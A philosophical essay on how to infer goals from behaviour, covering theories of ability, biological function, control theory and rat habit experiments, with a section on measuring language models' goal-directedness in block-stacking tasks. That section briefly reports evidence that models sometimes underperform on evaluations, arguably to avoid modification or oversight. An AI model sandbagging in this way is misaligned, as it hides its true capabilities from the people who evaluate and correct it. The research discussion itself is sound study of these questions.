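Jaster's account of ability uses intention rather than desire or trying. Desire is unsuitable because someone may want to go dancing but stay in bed because she wants to sleep even more, which is no evidence that she can't dance. Many philosophers count trying as an action, so an account based on it would also have to explain the ability to try. An intention typically starts an action without being one.

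To have an ability, an agent must also intend the act in some relevant situation. A patient in a coma might raise her arm every time she intended to, if she could intend anything. But if we hold the coma fixed, she doesn't intend to raise it in any situation, so her success rate is undefined or zero and she lacks the ability.

Which facts we hold fixed when we judge an ability depends on what we want to know. Suppose a swimmer standing by a pool doesn't want to get her hair wet. If we hold her reluctance fixed, she never intends to swim and so lacks the ability. Jaster thinks, plausibly, that we usually ignore such motives and say that she can swim here and now. So when we say that an agent can do something, we usually leave out the facts that would settle whether she has the goal of doing it.

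Ability guarantees the corresponding intention in only one narrow sense. If we hold every fact about the present situation fixed and assume determinism, the only relevant situation is the actual one, so an agent is able to do something only if she in fact intends it and succeeds. But nobody can establish that she has this kind of ability without first knowing what she intends.

The same difficulty affects ordinary abilities, since only intended cases count towards the success rate. Suppose an archer's arrow lands a hand's breadth to the left of the bull's-eye ten times. She has failed every time if she was aiming at the bull's-eye, but succeeded every time if she was aiming at a knot in the wood beside it. We can't tell which ability her shots are evidence for until we know what she was trying to hit. An account of ability based on this success rate presupposes a goal, at least in the cases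 it counts, so we can't use it to infer one from a record of outcomes alone.

### Two archers

A simple calculation shows how much a record of outcomes can leave undetermined. Suppose two archers each have 1,000 chances to shoot at a target. The first takes only 10% of her chances but hits with 90% of her shots. The second always shoots and hits 9% of the time. Assume that every shot is an attempt to hit the target and that only shots produce hits.

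| | First archer | Second archer |
|---|---|---|
| Openings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Shots | 100 | 1,000 |
| Hits | 90 | 90 |
| Hits per shot | 90% | 9% |
| Hits per opening | 9% | 9% |

Someone who later counted the arrows in the target would find 90 from each archer. But the first tried to hit it at one opening in ten and the second at every opening, and the first is ten times as accurate. In general,

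*h* = *q* × *a*

where *h* is the proportion of openings that end in a hit, *q* is the proportion at which the archer shoots, and *a* is the proportion of shots that hit. If we know only that *h* is 0.09, then *q* could be anything from 0.09 to 1.

Measuring the first archer's ability on its own doesn't help either. If we ask her to shoot at a practice range, we learn that *a* is 0.9 but nothing about *q*, because we set *q* to 1 by asking.

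### Luck, control and range

A success rate also doesn't distinguish control from luck. *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness* (Kikkert, 2022) argues that abilities can be robust in two ways. An agent has *local control* over an act if she can perform it in such a way that she would also have succeeded in all the most similar circumstances. An act is *globally available* to her to the extent that it is an option for her across many kinds of circumstances.

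A learner driver may have complete control when she parks on a quiet street in daylight, since she would still have managed it if the kerb had been a little closer. But parking isn't very globally available to her, because she may not know how to do it on a steep hill. By contrast, rolling a number lower than six with a fair die is an option almost anywhere, and the chance of success is five in six. But nobody who rolls a three controls the result, because a slightly different flick of the wrist could have produced a six.

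Kikkert requires success in all the most similar scenarios, not just most of them, because small risks add up. Suppose a translator has a 99% chance of getting each sentence right and the chances are independent. Each time she gets a sentence right, she seems to be exercising her ability. But her chance of translating 100 sentences without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a perfect translation of the whole text would depend a good deal on luck. If success in a high proportion of the scenarios were enough, she could exercise her ability on every sentence without exercising the ability to translate the text.

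The archer's 90% hit rate is also compatible with different degrees of control. If all her misses come on gusty days, she may have full control in still air. If they are scattered at random among her shots, perhaps none of her hits is fully under her control.

The requirement depends on which scenarios count as similar. In one of Kikkert's examples, Artemis hits a practice target without knowing that Apollo has bewitched all the others with a force field that repels her arrows. It seems she could easily have failed. Kikkert replies that the relevant scenarios are at least as normal for the task as the actual one. Artemis exercised her ability to hit targets because she would have hit this unbewitched target in slightly different conditions, though she didn't exercise an ability to hit targets on a bewitched range.

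Local control resembles persistence, because both concern whether small changes would spoil the result, and global availability resembles plasticity, because both concern the range of conditions in which the agent can succeed. These matches are inexact in several respects. If they were exact, the literature on ability would already contain the system-property theory under other names.

Local control doesn't require compensation. Someone who drops a key into a wide bucket at her feet would still succeed in a slight breeze or with her hand an inch to the left, without correcting for either. Persistence also doesn't guarantee anything like local control, since a heater that has compensated for every disturbance so far may already be at full power and unable to offset a further drop in temperature.

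Global availability is closer to plasticity. Rolling a number lower than six scores highly under both Braithwaite's definition and Kikkert's, since many ways of throwing the die lead to that result. But an act is globally available if it is an *option* in many circumstances, even if the agent never takes it, whereas a plastic system actually goes to its target. The locksmith would score highly on both of Kikkert's dimensions for opening your front door, even if they walked past it every day and never tried to open it.

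Goals don't require control either. A gambler who needs a six has the goal of rolling one, although she can't make it more likely.

### Systems that cannot hold back

A thermostat always responds to a cold room. In this it resembles what Jaster calls *non-agentive* abilities, such as the abilities to sweat, to smell and to read street signs without meaning to, where a trigger takes the place of the intention. Someone has the ability to sweat if she sweats in a sufficient proportion of the relevant situations in which her body needs cooling. Hawley made the related point that we neither know nor fail to know how to produce white blood cells, because we can't try to produce them.

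Jaster writes about agents, but the same form of account fits a thermostat. A thermostat can keep a room warm if it turns on the heat in a sufficient proportion of the situations in which the room is too cold. An observer can create that situation by opening a window, and the thermostat doesn't decide whether to respond. In the archers' terms, *q* is always 1, so the proportion of openings that end in success measures the ability. For the locksmith, the condition requires both a locked door and an intention to open it, and an observer can't produce the intention by locking the door.

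An agent can have a capacity without the corresponding tendency only if something can hold the capacity back, and agents differ in how many things can do so. A well-fed falcon may stay on its perch while pigeons fly by, but an observer can get it to hunt by letting it go hungry. A thermostat with an off switch can also stay idle in a cold room, but then its owner is holding it back. People can withhold an ability for almost any reason, including a promise or a grudge.

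A thermostat's inability to hold back doesn't give it a goal, since a marble can't avoid rolling either. The inability shows only that a system able to reach the target also tends to do so, and whether that tendency amounts to a goal is still disputed. Jaster's account doesn't settle this, because she defines the relevant trigger as one to which the response counts as a *success*. To apply that definition to a thermostat, we would already need a standard by which warming a cold room is a success and warming a hot one isn't.

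### Exercised ability as evidence

A defender of the inference can reply that step 1 is about using an ability, not merely having it. The falcon keeps catching pigeons, and each catch takes effort. If the locksmith opened your door five nights in a row, although you changed the lock every morning, you would have good reason to think he meant to get in, even though ability alone doesn't imply intention. When an agent can withhold an ability, using it reliably is good evidence of a goal because the agent could have done something else.

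The archers' formula supports this reply. Since *a* can't exceed 1, *q* must be at least as large as *h*. An archer who hits the target at 9% of openings may have shot at very few of them, but one who hits it at 90% must have shot at 90% or more. The more often an agent succeeds when it has the chance, the less plausible it is that it only has the ability to succeed.

To use this argument, an observer has to count the times the agent could have acted but didn't. These are easy to overlook, because a locksmith at work attracts more notice than one walking past a door. An observer could calculate from a log of her jobs that she opened 98% of the locks she worked on, but the log wouldn't include the locks she never tried to open, such as yours.

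The argument also assumes that the success comes from using an ability to produce that outcome. Suppose another smoker, Ann, also taps on her box and annoys Joe every time, just as Susie does, but smokes only for pleasure and hasn't noticed him. We could distinguish them by giving both women a soft packet that makes no noise. Susie would see that Joe was calm and probably try something else, while Ann would carry on smoking contentedly. This is James's test again. It checks whether the agent makes up for a failure to reach the outcome, so it works even though Susie is wrong about her own method.

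Even reliable use of the ability is good evidence only that the locksmith meant to open the door on those five nights, not that she cares about open doors. Your landlord may have hired her to check the locks, in which case she'll stop when he stops paying. Habit can also lead an agent to keep using an ability after it has lost the goal, as when a rat keeps pressing a lever for a reward it no longer wants.

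We can also learn about an agent's goals from its failures if we know how able it is. We learn little about what a poor archer wants when she misses, but if an excellent archer passes up nine out of ten chances to shoot, we have some reason to think that hitting the target doesn't matter much to her, unless she has few arrows and is saving them for the easiest shots. It would therefore be useful to compare what an agent achieves with what it could have achieved by trying its best.

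### Measuring performance against capability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, made this comparison for language models. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with its capabilities − random performance)

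A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its ability, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. If the archers' baseline is never hitting the target, the first archer scores 0.09/0.9 = 0.1 and the second scores 0.09/0.09 = 1, although they hit the target equally often.

The models worked in a simple text-based world of blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. To find out how well a model could measure, Everitt and colleagues separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block. They then used its errors to run 10,000 simulations of how high a tower it would build if it measured equally carefully in the full task. Other tasks required a model to divide the blocks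 into two towers of roughly equal height. In one version, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and there was also a 20% chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia would appear.

The experiments covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 random seeds per task and three, four or five blocks. Most models didn't make full use of their capabilities. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a suboptimal tower without taking them.

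Performance and goal-directedness sometimes diverged. No model was perfect at building the two towers when actions could go wrong, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their capabilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified tower in isolation but did no better than the others on the full task, so they scored lower on goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell well short of what it could do.

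To test whether the longer conversations in the full tasks might explain the shortfall, Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the separate steps within one long conversation. The models generally still did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. In another test, which resembles the case of Russell's sparrows, a model had to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower fell when it reached a certain height, and the model could then rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, those more willing to rebuild also scored higher on the main tasks. This gives some support to the idea that the score measures a fairly general trait, although all the tests took place in the same small environment.

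The measure still assumes that a model does its best on the small tasks, because it treats performance on them as the model's full capability. A model that made half an effort at everything would seem less capable than it was and could score close to 1. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes underperform during evaluations, arguably to avoid modification or oversight.

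Everitt and colleagues also measured only how far a model pursued the goal in its instructions. They note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. A model with a low score may therefore have been pursuing another goal rather than making little effort. Similarly, the locksmith who passes your door may be hurrying to open someone else's.

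## Functions, goals and functional kinds

A biologist can explain much of how a falcon catches a pigeon without mentioning a goal. The falcon's eyes pick out the moving pigeon, its wings turn it when the pigeon turns, and its talons grip. These are functions, and biologists discuss functions far more often than goals. If a system's goals followed from the functions of its parts or of its behaviour, we could use what biologists know about functions to support step 3. Step 3 would also be better supported if systems that reach their targets despite perturbations formed a kind, so that we could learn about the others by studying one of them.

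### Antlers and plankton

Only processes, activities and behaviour can have goals. A stag's antlers help it win mates, but they have no goal, because they don't do anything by themselves. As Okasha explains, Mayr regarded such features as "executive organs" that carry out goal-directed processes, as the heart carries out the circulation of blood.

We can usually restate the goal of an animal's behaviour as a goal of the animal. If the goal of migration is to reach a warmer climate, then that is also the swallow's goal in flying south. But not every function can be restated as a goal of the animal. The function of the swallow's heart is to pump blood, but the swallow isn't trying to pump blood.

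When behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two often look identical, as when a bird dances to attract a mate. In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright argued that they can differ, using the example of some freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. He said experiments with artificial lights can show that the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around the plankton roughly constant. He took its function to be keeping their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight.

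Okasha corrects the biology in the plankton example. Light is the main cue, but oxygen is unlikely to be the benefit. The leading hypothesis is that the plankton are avoiding predators. Okasha thinks the example still shows that a function can be something that merely accompanies the goal.

That depends on why the plankton are safer at one depth than another. If their predators live near the surface, bright light is only a sign of danger, and an experimenter who shaded the water could bring the plankton up to be eaten. But if the predators hunt by sight, dim light itself protects the plankton, so the light level and their safety are part of the same causal chain.

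Okasha argues separately that when one effect leads to another, it is partly a matter of convention which one we call the function. Suppose a falcon's chase leads to catching a pigeon, which leads to well-fed chicks. If feeding the chicks helps the falcon to leave descendants, so does catching the pigeon, so either effect could be the function of the chase. Okasha thinks the choice of "the" goal is probably also partly conventional. In a chain of effects, we can therefore always choose the same effect as both the function and the goal.

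### Three accounts of function

According to Tugby, Nagel and the philosopher Christopher Boorse hold that a part or activity has a function because it contributes to some goal of the system. Shivering, for example, has the function of helping to keep the body at 37 °C. People sometimes call such accounts "goal theories", as Bigelow and Pargetter mention in *Functions*. If the system-property theory is right about goals, a goal theorist can explain functions in purely causal terms too.

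But some contributions to a goal don't seem to be functions. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, points out that adrenalin speeds up metabolism and so helps overweight people lose harmful fat, but that isn't what adrenalin is for. He was criticising the idea that functions are contributions to health, but a goal theorist who counts health among the body's goals has the same problem. Cummins also objected to Nagel's 1961 analysis, on which a part's function is something the system could not do without that part. My left kidney's function is to remove waste from my blood, although my right kidney could do this alone.

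*Selected-effect* accounts explain functions by history instead. The function of the heart is to pump blood, not to make noise, because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce and the noise did not. Godfrey-Smith (1993) writes in *Functions* that Wright's 1973 article changed the direction of the debate, and that a lot of later work refined his idea. On these accounts, antlers can have a function whether or not anything has a goal.

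A selected effect can even work against the organism. Okasha describes fruit flies in which genes on the X chromosome destroy sperm that carry a Y chromosome. The male produces far fewer sperm, but the genes spread because a larger share of his surviving sperm carry them. Destroying the sperm would be a function of these genes on a selected-effect account, even though it doesn't contribute to any goal of the fly.

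In another of Okasha's examples, a parasite called the lancet liver fluke makes an ant climb to the top of a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself there. This makes a sheep more likely to eat the ant, which the fluke needs to complete its life cycle. If we put the ant on another blade and it climbed that one too, we would have some evidence that it was disposed to reach the top. But climbing benefits the fluke, not the ant, and Okasha says it is as if the ant had two incompatible goals.

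Cummins's own account needs neither goals nor history. Suppose we want to explain how a system *s* is able to do something, such as how an assembly line is able to produce cars. We analyse this into simpler capacities of the workers and machines, together with the order in which they use them. A part *x* has the function of doing F, relative to this analysis, if:

1. *x* is capable of doing F in *s*; and
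2. the analysis correctly explains the capacity of *s* partly by appealing to the capacity of *x* to do F.

The heart functions as a pump relative to an explanation of how the body transports food and oxygen. We could also explain how the body makes a throbbing noise, and relative to that explanation the heart would function as a noise-maker. Cummins replies that an analysis is worth giving only to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's and different in type, and that the way the parts are organised explains much of the whole's capacity. The heart's noise is too similar to the body's for the second analysis to be worth giving. He accepts that this is a matter of degree.

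This account suits biologists who study how a body works without asking how it evolved. If flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, their wings would still have the function of enabling them to fly. But Cummins's account has trouble with parts that fail. He says anything with the function of pumping must be capable of pumping, so a heart too damaged to pump would no longer have that function. On a selected-effect account, the heart would still have that function but fail to perform it.

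### A falcon without ancestors

Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, the debris forms an exact copy of a falcon that is in the next field. (The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a copy of himself, now known as Swampman, forming this way.) The copy chases pigeons, turns when they turn and usually catches them. It can do everything the other falcon can, but it has no parents, and no ancestors whose talons helped them survive.

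| Account of functions | Are the copy's talons for gripping? | Is the copy trying to catch pigeons? |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to a goal, with the system-property theory of goals | Yes | Yes |
| Selected effect | No | The account doesn't settle this |
| Cummins | Yes, relative to its capacity to catch pigeons | The account doesn't settle this |

The copy's talons grip as well as any falcon's, so it is odd to deny that they are for gripping. A selected-effect theorist can reply that functions are supposed to explain why a part is there, and that nothing earlier talons did explains why the copy has them. This reply is more convincing if the copy has a crumpled wing. A falcon hatched with such a wing would have a defect, because natural selection favoured wings that enabled flight. But the copy did not descend from flying birds, so it is hard to say what its wing ought to be like.

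If we use natural selection to explain goals as well as functions, the copy would have no goal, although it would pass every test that the hatched falcon passes. Step 3 would be right about the hatched falcon but wrong about the copy, and nobody could tell them apart by watching them. Such copies don't occur, so this would make no practical difference, but it means that having a goal could not consist in robust success.

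It seems more natural to say that both falcons are after the pigeon. Anyone who wanted to save the pigeon would have to take the same precautions against either. This favours explaining goals by how a system works now, as system-property theorists do with the missile that comes together in a scrapyard. We could consistently still explain functions by history, but then the copy's talons would have no function, even though it hunts with them.

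### Whether goal-directed systems form a kind

If goals depend on how a system works now, we still have to ask whether systems with goals have enough in common to be worth grouping together. A *functional kind* is a class whose members belong to it because of what they do. Clocks, for example, all tell the time, though some use springs, some vibrating quartz and others dripping water. Philosophers use the term *multiple realisation* for cases like this, where different materials and mechanisms can do the same job.

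Some functional kinds are of little use for induction. Umbrellas, roofs and caves all keep off the rain, but we can't infer anything about caves from the fact that umbrellas turn inside out in a strong wind.

Cummins suggests why some functional kinds are more useful than others. A symbol in a circuit diagram stands for any component with a certain capacity, so one diagram can explain many devices with different components, as long as the components are connected in the same way. For a similar reason, he thinks a person and a machine might solve a problem in substantially the same way. A bell and a synthesizer that make similar sounds have no such common explanation, because the bell's organisation explains very little of its sound. So we can learn about one member of a functional kind from another when they share an organisation as well as a result.

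Okasha gives three reasons to doubt that goal-directed systems form a scientifically important kind. One is that biologists rarely use the term. He searched a database for articles from 1900 to 2021 with "goal-directed" or "goal-directedness" in the title, abstract or keywords, and found 14,105, of which only 198 were in biology journals. He accepts that this proves little, because people can attribute goals without using the term.

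A more serious reason is that the class is so varied. It is supposed to include embryonic development, wound healing, migration, the writing of an article and the operation of an engine, all of which reliably reach an endpoint despite perturbations. But a tadpole becomes a frog, a salamander regrows a limb and a salmon finds its stream in quite different ways, and Okasha says that we learn nothing about the others by understanding one of them.

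Finally, he cites psychological evidence that people readily see purposes where there are none, a tendency that may also affect scientists and philosophers. He suggests that a firefly's mating display and an immune system's production of T cells belong together only because we react to them similarly. An animal's behaviour looks to us as if the animal were consciously aiming at something, and an internal process looks to us as if an agent had designed it for a purpose. On this *projectivist* view, we project goals onto nature instead of discovering them there.

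Woodfield held that a goal-directed process comes from an inner state that resembles wanting, a view Nagel criticised. Projectivists don't have to find anything like a desire in the immune system, since they claim only that the process affects us in a certain way. Okasha allows that projectivism could be false. He thinks goal-directed processes might still form a kind if each depended on an inner representation of its endpoint, but not if they share only a pattern of behaviour.

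However, our reaction could have a real basis. We may react the same way to the frog under James's jar and to Romeo at the wall because both find a way round obstacles, which an experimenter can check. Okasha agrees that goal-directed processes show striking regularities of this kind, but he doubts that the similarity goes any deeper. We can test that by looking for generalisations that hold across goal-directed processes.

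### Generalisations from control theory

Control theory is the obvious place to look for a science of goal-directed systems. It is the mathematics of systems that regulate something, usually by measuring their error and correcting it, and some of its results don't depend on what the system is made of. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, quote Michael Levin and Daniel Dennett's claim that engineers have had a practical science of goal-directed mechanisms since the 1940s and 1950s, and that biologists should "catch up".

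One concerns steady disturbances. Suppose a heater supplies 2 units of heat an hour for every degree that the room is below 20 °C. If the room loses 4 units an hour, it settles at 18 °C, because the heater has to be 2 degrees short of its target to supply that much heat. In general, if the heater supplies *K* units per degree and the room loses *L*, the final temperature is

T = 20 − *L*/*K*

Any regulator whose response is proportional to its error will fall short in this way. If a system returns exactly to its target under a steady disturbance, an engineer can infer that it does something more, such as adding up its past errors or sensing the disturbance directly. This inference from how robustly a system behaves to how it works applies to kidneys as well as heaters.

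Another result concerns delay. Suppose that the sensor of the machine that steers towards a light is one step out of date. Each correction is then *k* times the machine's previous distance, so its position *x*, measured from the light, changes according to

*x*(next) = *x*(now) − *k* × *x*(previous)

With a *k* of 1.5, the machine would settle at the light if there were no delay. With the delay, if it has been standing 8 metres away, its next distances are 4, 16, 10, 14 and 29 metres, and its swings grow over time. To settle, it needs a *k* between 0 and 1 instead of between 0 and 2. People have the same problem with a shower whose hot water takes ten seconds to arrive, and they can also solve it by making smaller adjustments.

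So learning how one member of the class fails can tell us about others. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow reasoned this way when they compared the overshooting machine with patients with damage to the cerebellum. This is good evidence against Okasha's claim that understanding one goal-directed process tells us nothing about the rest.

But the generalisations hold for feedback systems, which are not the same class as goal-directed systems. The heater that sets itself at dawn will never overcorrect for the room's temperature, because it doesn't measure it. Much of the same mathematics also describes a marble coming to rest in a bowl, and the marble doesn't need a goal for the mathematics to apply. The results also depend on details such as *k* and the length of the delay, which we can't learn just from knowing that a system is robust. We could not have predicted from the behaviour of heaters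 that tadpoles recover from thioridazine but not from ivermectin.

Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, looks for a different common measure, quantifying a system's agency by how well it resolves conflicts between its parts. Resolving these conflicts can require the system to give up a short-term gain for a better result later. A similar idea distinguishes James's frog, which swims down to get out from under the jar, from the bubbles, which only rise. A shared scale would let us compare cells with animals, but it would support induction only if systems with similar scores were also alike in other ways.

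### Whether biologists need goals

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, attack the use of goals in biology more broadly. They criticise the claim that every organism, even one without a nervous system, is an agent with a capacity for goal-directed activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. In their view, there are only two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, which natural selection explains, and the other requires mental representations, which only some animals have. On this view, yeast, ferns and mammals share no goal-directedness beyond adaptation.

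Their main argument is that an outcome alone is not good evidence of a goal. A stem cell may turn into a more specialised cell, or it may fail to do so and die. If we infer its goal from whatever happens, we could say that its goal was to specialise or to die, and neither claim would explain anything. Similarly, saying that a wound heals because the body has the goal of healing doesn't help us predict when healing will go wrong. Biologists explain healing by the signals that cells exchange, and use natural selection to explain why those signals work so well.

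DiFrisco and Gawne also warn against judging behaviour by whether it looks beneficial. Male antechinuses, which are small marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they become anaemic, bleed internally and die soon afterwards. Males that experimenters keep away from females live longer. We have to count offspring to find out whether this seemingly self-destructive behaviour is an adaptation. Some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water. DiFrisco and Gawne say that even this behaviour is goal-directed only because of past selection.

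In Quanta Magazine (2026), DiFrisco adds that agency is a psychological concept and applying it to all living things risks implying that they have hidden self-awareness.

The argument about evidence works against inferring a goal from a single outcome, but it is less effective against experiments like those Wright described. By moving a lamp, an experimenter can find out whether plankton are tracking light and predict what they will do in the shade, without counting their offspring or knowing how they evolved. DiFrisco and Gawne could reply that this is just the ordinary study of mechanisms, and that the word "goal" adds nothing to it. But identifying goal-directedness with adaptation also has a problem. If lightning made a copy of a bacterium, the copy would swim towards food exactly as the original did, yet on this view only the original's swimming would be goal-directed.

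Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, agrees that a claim that mechanisms and natural selection can't explain agency would need strong evidence, but he complains that DiFrisco and Gawne have "tilted at a broad target". Bourrat and Barron describe a more modest position, which separates whether a system is a candidate for having goals from whether it is useful to explain it by goals.

To decide whether something is a candidate for having goals, Bourrat and Barron imagine moving it at random within its normal environment and ask whether it would survive and reproduce. A gene would not, because it can be copied only at the right place in a larger system. Most organs would die unless a surgeon reconnected them, but many cells would survive, and so would a hive of bees. On this test, regulating water in the blood, Nagel's standard example, could not be a goal of the kidneys, though it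 might be a goal of the person. Bourrat and Barron think that explanations that cite goals can be shorter than detailed ones and can suggest hypotheses, even for systems that aren't candidates. They also warn that such explanations can leave out critical details and lead to wrong conclusions.

Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, defend a stronger claim, that biologists can't do without agency. They define an agent as a system that:

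1. has a purpose, which is some state of the system;
2. realises that purpose as fully as possible when its environment changes; and
3. is itself a cause of the purpose being realised.

The last condition is meant to exclude the marble, although they admit that philosophers disagree about what it means for a system to cause its own behaviour. A standard example of an organism responding flexibly is the bryozoan, a small aquatic animal, growing defensive spines when it detects chemicals from sea slugs.

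Desmond and Huneman accept that natural selection may explain why organisms have the purposes they do. Stags want mates because stags that didn't compete for them left no descendants. But it doesn't follow that we can explain what a stag does now without mentioning its purposes. They examine attempts to replace explanations that mention purposes and conclude that none has succeeded yet.

Yet they don't think agency is part of the world in the way mass is. Following Kant, they argue that because we are rational agents ourselves, we can't avoid seeing organisms as agents. Like Okasha's projectivist, they trace goals partly to the observer, but they attribute this to reason rather than to an evolved bias that we might correct.

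Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* sets two requirements for a scientifically respectable account of agency. The account must find a place for agency among causes, and show that agency is indispensable to explanation. Desmond and Huneman try to meet only the second. If they are right, biologists may have to go on explaining the falcon's turns by its goal of catching the pigeon, but that goal is not a further cause we could discover in the falcon alongside its eyes and wings.

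## Whether the target must be represented inside the system

Desmond and Huneman don't expect to find the falcon's goal among the causes of its behaviour, but other philosophers think it must be one of those causes. On this second view, the falcon has a *representation* of the outcome, an inner state that stands for catching the pigeon and helps to make the falcon turn when the pigeon turns. Robust success is then only a sign of a goal, because a falcon could have either the representation or the success without the other.

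This view easily accounts for goals that nobody reaches. A salmon can remember the smell of its home stream after the stream has dried up, and Smith can imagine a spaceship that travels faster than light. The view also explains how a future outcome can affect what an animal does now, since the representation exists before the outcome.

Okasha adds an argument from human behaviour. People often pursue something briefly and then do something else, or give up when their first attempt fails. Such behaviour is neither very persistent nor very plastic, but we still call it goal-directed. Okasha thinks we do so because it comes from a conscious representation of a goal, not because it resembles the regulation of body temperature.

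### Wanting, programs and goal-states

Okasha reports that, for Woodfield, our core concept of goal-directedness involves wanting to achieve a goal, and a broader concept covers any process produced by an inner state suitably analogous to wanting. How much the broader concept covers depends on which analogies count as suitable. Hunger and a thermostat's setting both lead to different behaviour in different circumstances, and that behaviour stops when a certain condition is met. But unlike hunger, the setting doesn't feel like anything and has no other wants to compete with. Nagel objected that nothing like a desire guides a tadpole's development. His objection assumes that this development has a goal, so Woodfield could answer it by denying that it does.

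Mayr replaced wanting with an evolved program that encodes the endpoint at which the process stops. Because many animals learn, he distinguished closed programs, which the genes fix, from open programs, which experience can modify. Nagel raised the case of the knee jerk and also objected that the idea of an open program is obscure. Okasha's own objection is more damaging. Whether a gene is active often depends on environmental triggers, so it is hard to maintain that a genetic program starts the process, which Mayr considered its essential role.

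According to Frederick Adams's 1979 goal-state theory, a system is goal-directed, roughly, if it represents a goal-state, receives feedback about its present state, and uses that feedback to reduce the difference between the two. A digital thermostat qualifies because it stores the target temperature as a number, such as 20, measures the room's temperature, and turns on the heat while the measurement is below the target.

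Okasha thinks an inner representation of the endpoint is the most promising candidate for a mechanism that all goal-directed processes share. Such a mechanism could work by comparing the represented state with the actual one, but he notes that only some goal-directed animal behaviour works this way. He prefers representations to Mayr's programs because biologists need the notion of representation anyway, and because conscious human aims are one kind of representation.

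### How little a representation can be

The standard objection to requiring an internal representation of the target concerns simple systems. Nagel argued that organisms incapable of intentions, parts of organisms, and machines can all have goals. A bacterium swims up a chemical gradient but presumably has no thoughts about where it is going.

The usual reply is that representations don't have to be conscious or belong to the organism as a whole. Cognitive scientists explain a good deal with *sub-personal* representations, which are states of part of a system, such as the brain's running estimate of where your hand is. A bacterium or an organ might have such states without having thoughts.

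This reply needs a lower limit on what counts as a representation. Suppose one room has a digital thermostat and another has a radiator valve containing wax, which expands as the room warms and shuts off the hot water. A knob sets the temperature at which the valve closes. If the knob's position represents 20 °C, it is hard to see why the angle of a bowl doesn't represent the marble's resting place, since tilting the bowl changes where the marble rests. But if the knob's position represents nothing, only the digital thermostat has a goal, although both rooms stay equally warm.

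Someone who treats behaviour only as evidence can accept the second result, but they still have to explain what makes a state stand for a particular outcome. They can't say that it stands for whatever outcome the system reaches, because then the representation would add nothing to robust success. One useful mark of a representation is that it can differ from what happens. If the digital thermostat's sensor reads 10 degrees too low, the room settles at 30 °C while the stored number is still 20, so we can say that the thermostat has failed. We couldn't say this if we identified goals with attractors. But the stored number stands for a temperature only because engineers designed the thermostat that way, and we can't say the same of a salmon's memory.

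This view is even harder to apply to development. Okasha points out that states of the genome would presumably have to represent the adult form, which is a more controversial claim than saying that brain states represent the world. On this view, a normal face could be the tadpole's goal if the tadpole compares its face with a stored pattern, but not if each piece of cartilage only adjusts to its neighbours, because then nothing in the tadpole represents a normal face, however reliably one develops.

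### Making the food unpleasant

Psychologists have developed two tests of whether an animal acts for an outcome that it represents. In both, a hungry rat first learns to press a lever that delivers food pellets. The rat may press because it wants the pellet and knows that pressing produces one. Or, as Edward Thorndike's law of effect (1911) implies, each reward may have strengthened a connection between the lever and the act of pressing, in which case the rat doesn't need to represent the pellet at all. Both explanations predict that the rat will press as long as the pellets keep coming.

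The first test, *outcome devaluation*, separates them in four steps:

1. The rat learns to press the lever for pellets.
2. The rat eats some pellets that it did not have to press for, and the experimenter then gives it an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill. It comes to dislike the pellets.
3. The rat can press the lever again, but no pellets arrive, and the experimenter counts the presses.
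4. Pressing produces pellets again, to check that the rat really dislikes them.

The third step must deliver no pellets, because their taste could punish the rat for pressing, which would weaken even a habit. If the rat presses less without them, it must be combining two things it learned separately: that pressing produces these pellets, and that the pellets are now unpleasant.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) gave hungry rats two kinds of food. The rats earned one by pressing a lever and received the other regardless of what they did. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated within each session in the second. Illness then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and the control group an aversion to the free food. In both experiments, the experimental group pressed less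 than the control group when tested without food. Neither illness itself nor a stronger aversion can explain the difference, since both groups had been ill and later tests showed that their aversions were equally strong. The groups differed in whether the food they now disliked was the one that pressing had produced.

### When practice produces a habit

The rats in those experiments had earned only about 100 rewards, according to Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*. In 1982, Adams tested the effect of longer training by letting one group earn 100 rewards and another 500, with a reward for every press. He then made half of each group averse to the food and compared them with the other half.

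| Rewards earned in training | Presses by averse rats when no food came | Presses by averse rats when food returned |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fewer than controls | Fewer than controls |
| 500 | About as many as controls | Fewer than controls |

The last column shows that the overtrained rats also disliked the food. Yet until the food reappeared, they pressed the lever as readily as rats that still liked it. Their pressing had become a habit that the lever triggered regardless of how much they valued the food.

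An overtrained rat can therefore get food reliably during training without acting for the outcome. Past rewards built a habit of pressing in response to the lever, and pressing still produces food. An observer who saw only the training could not tell this rat from one that pressed because it wanted the next pellet.

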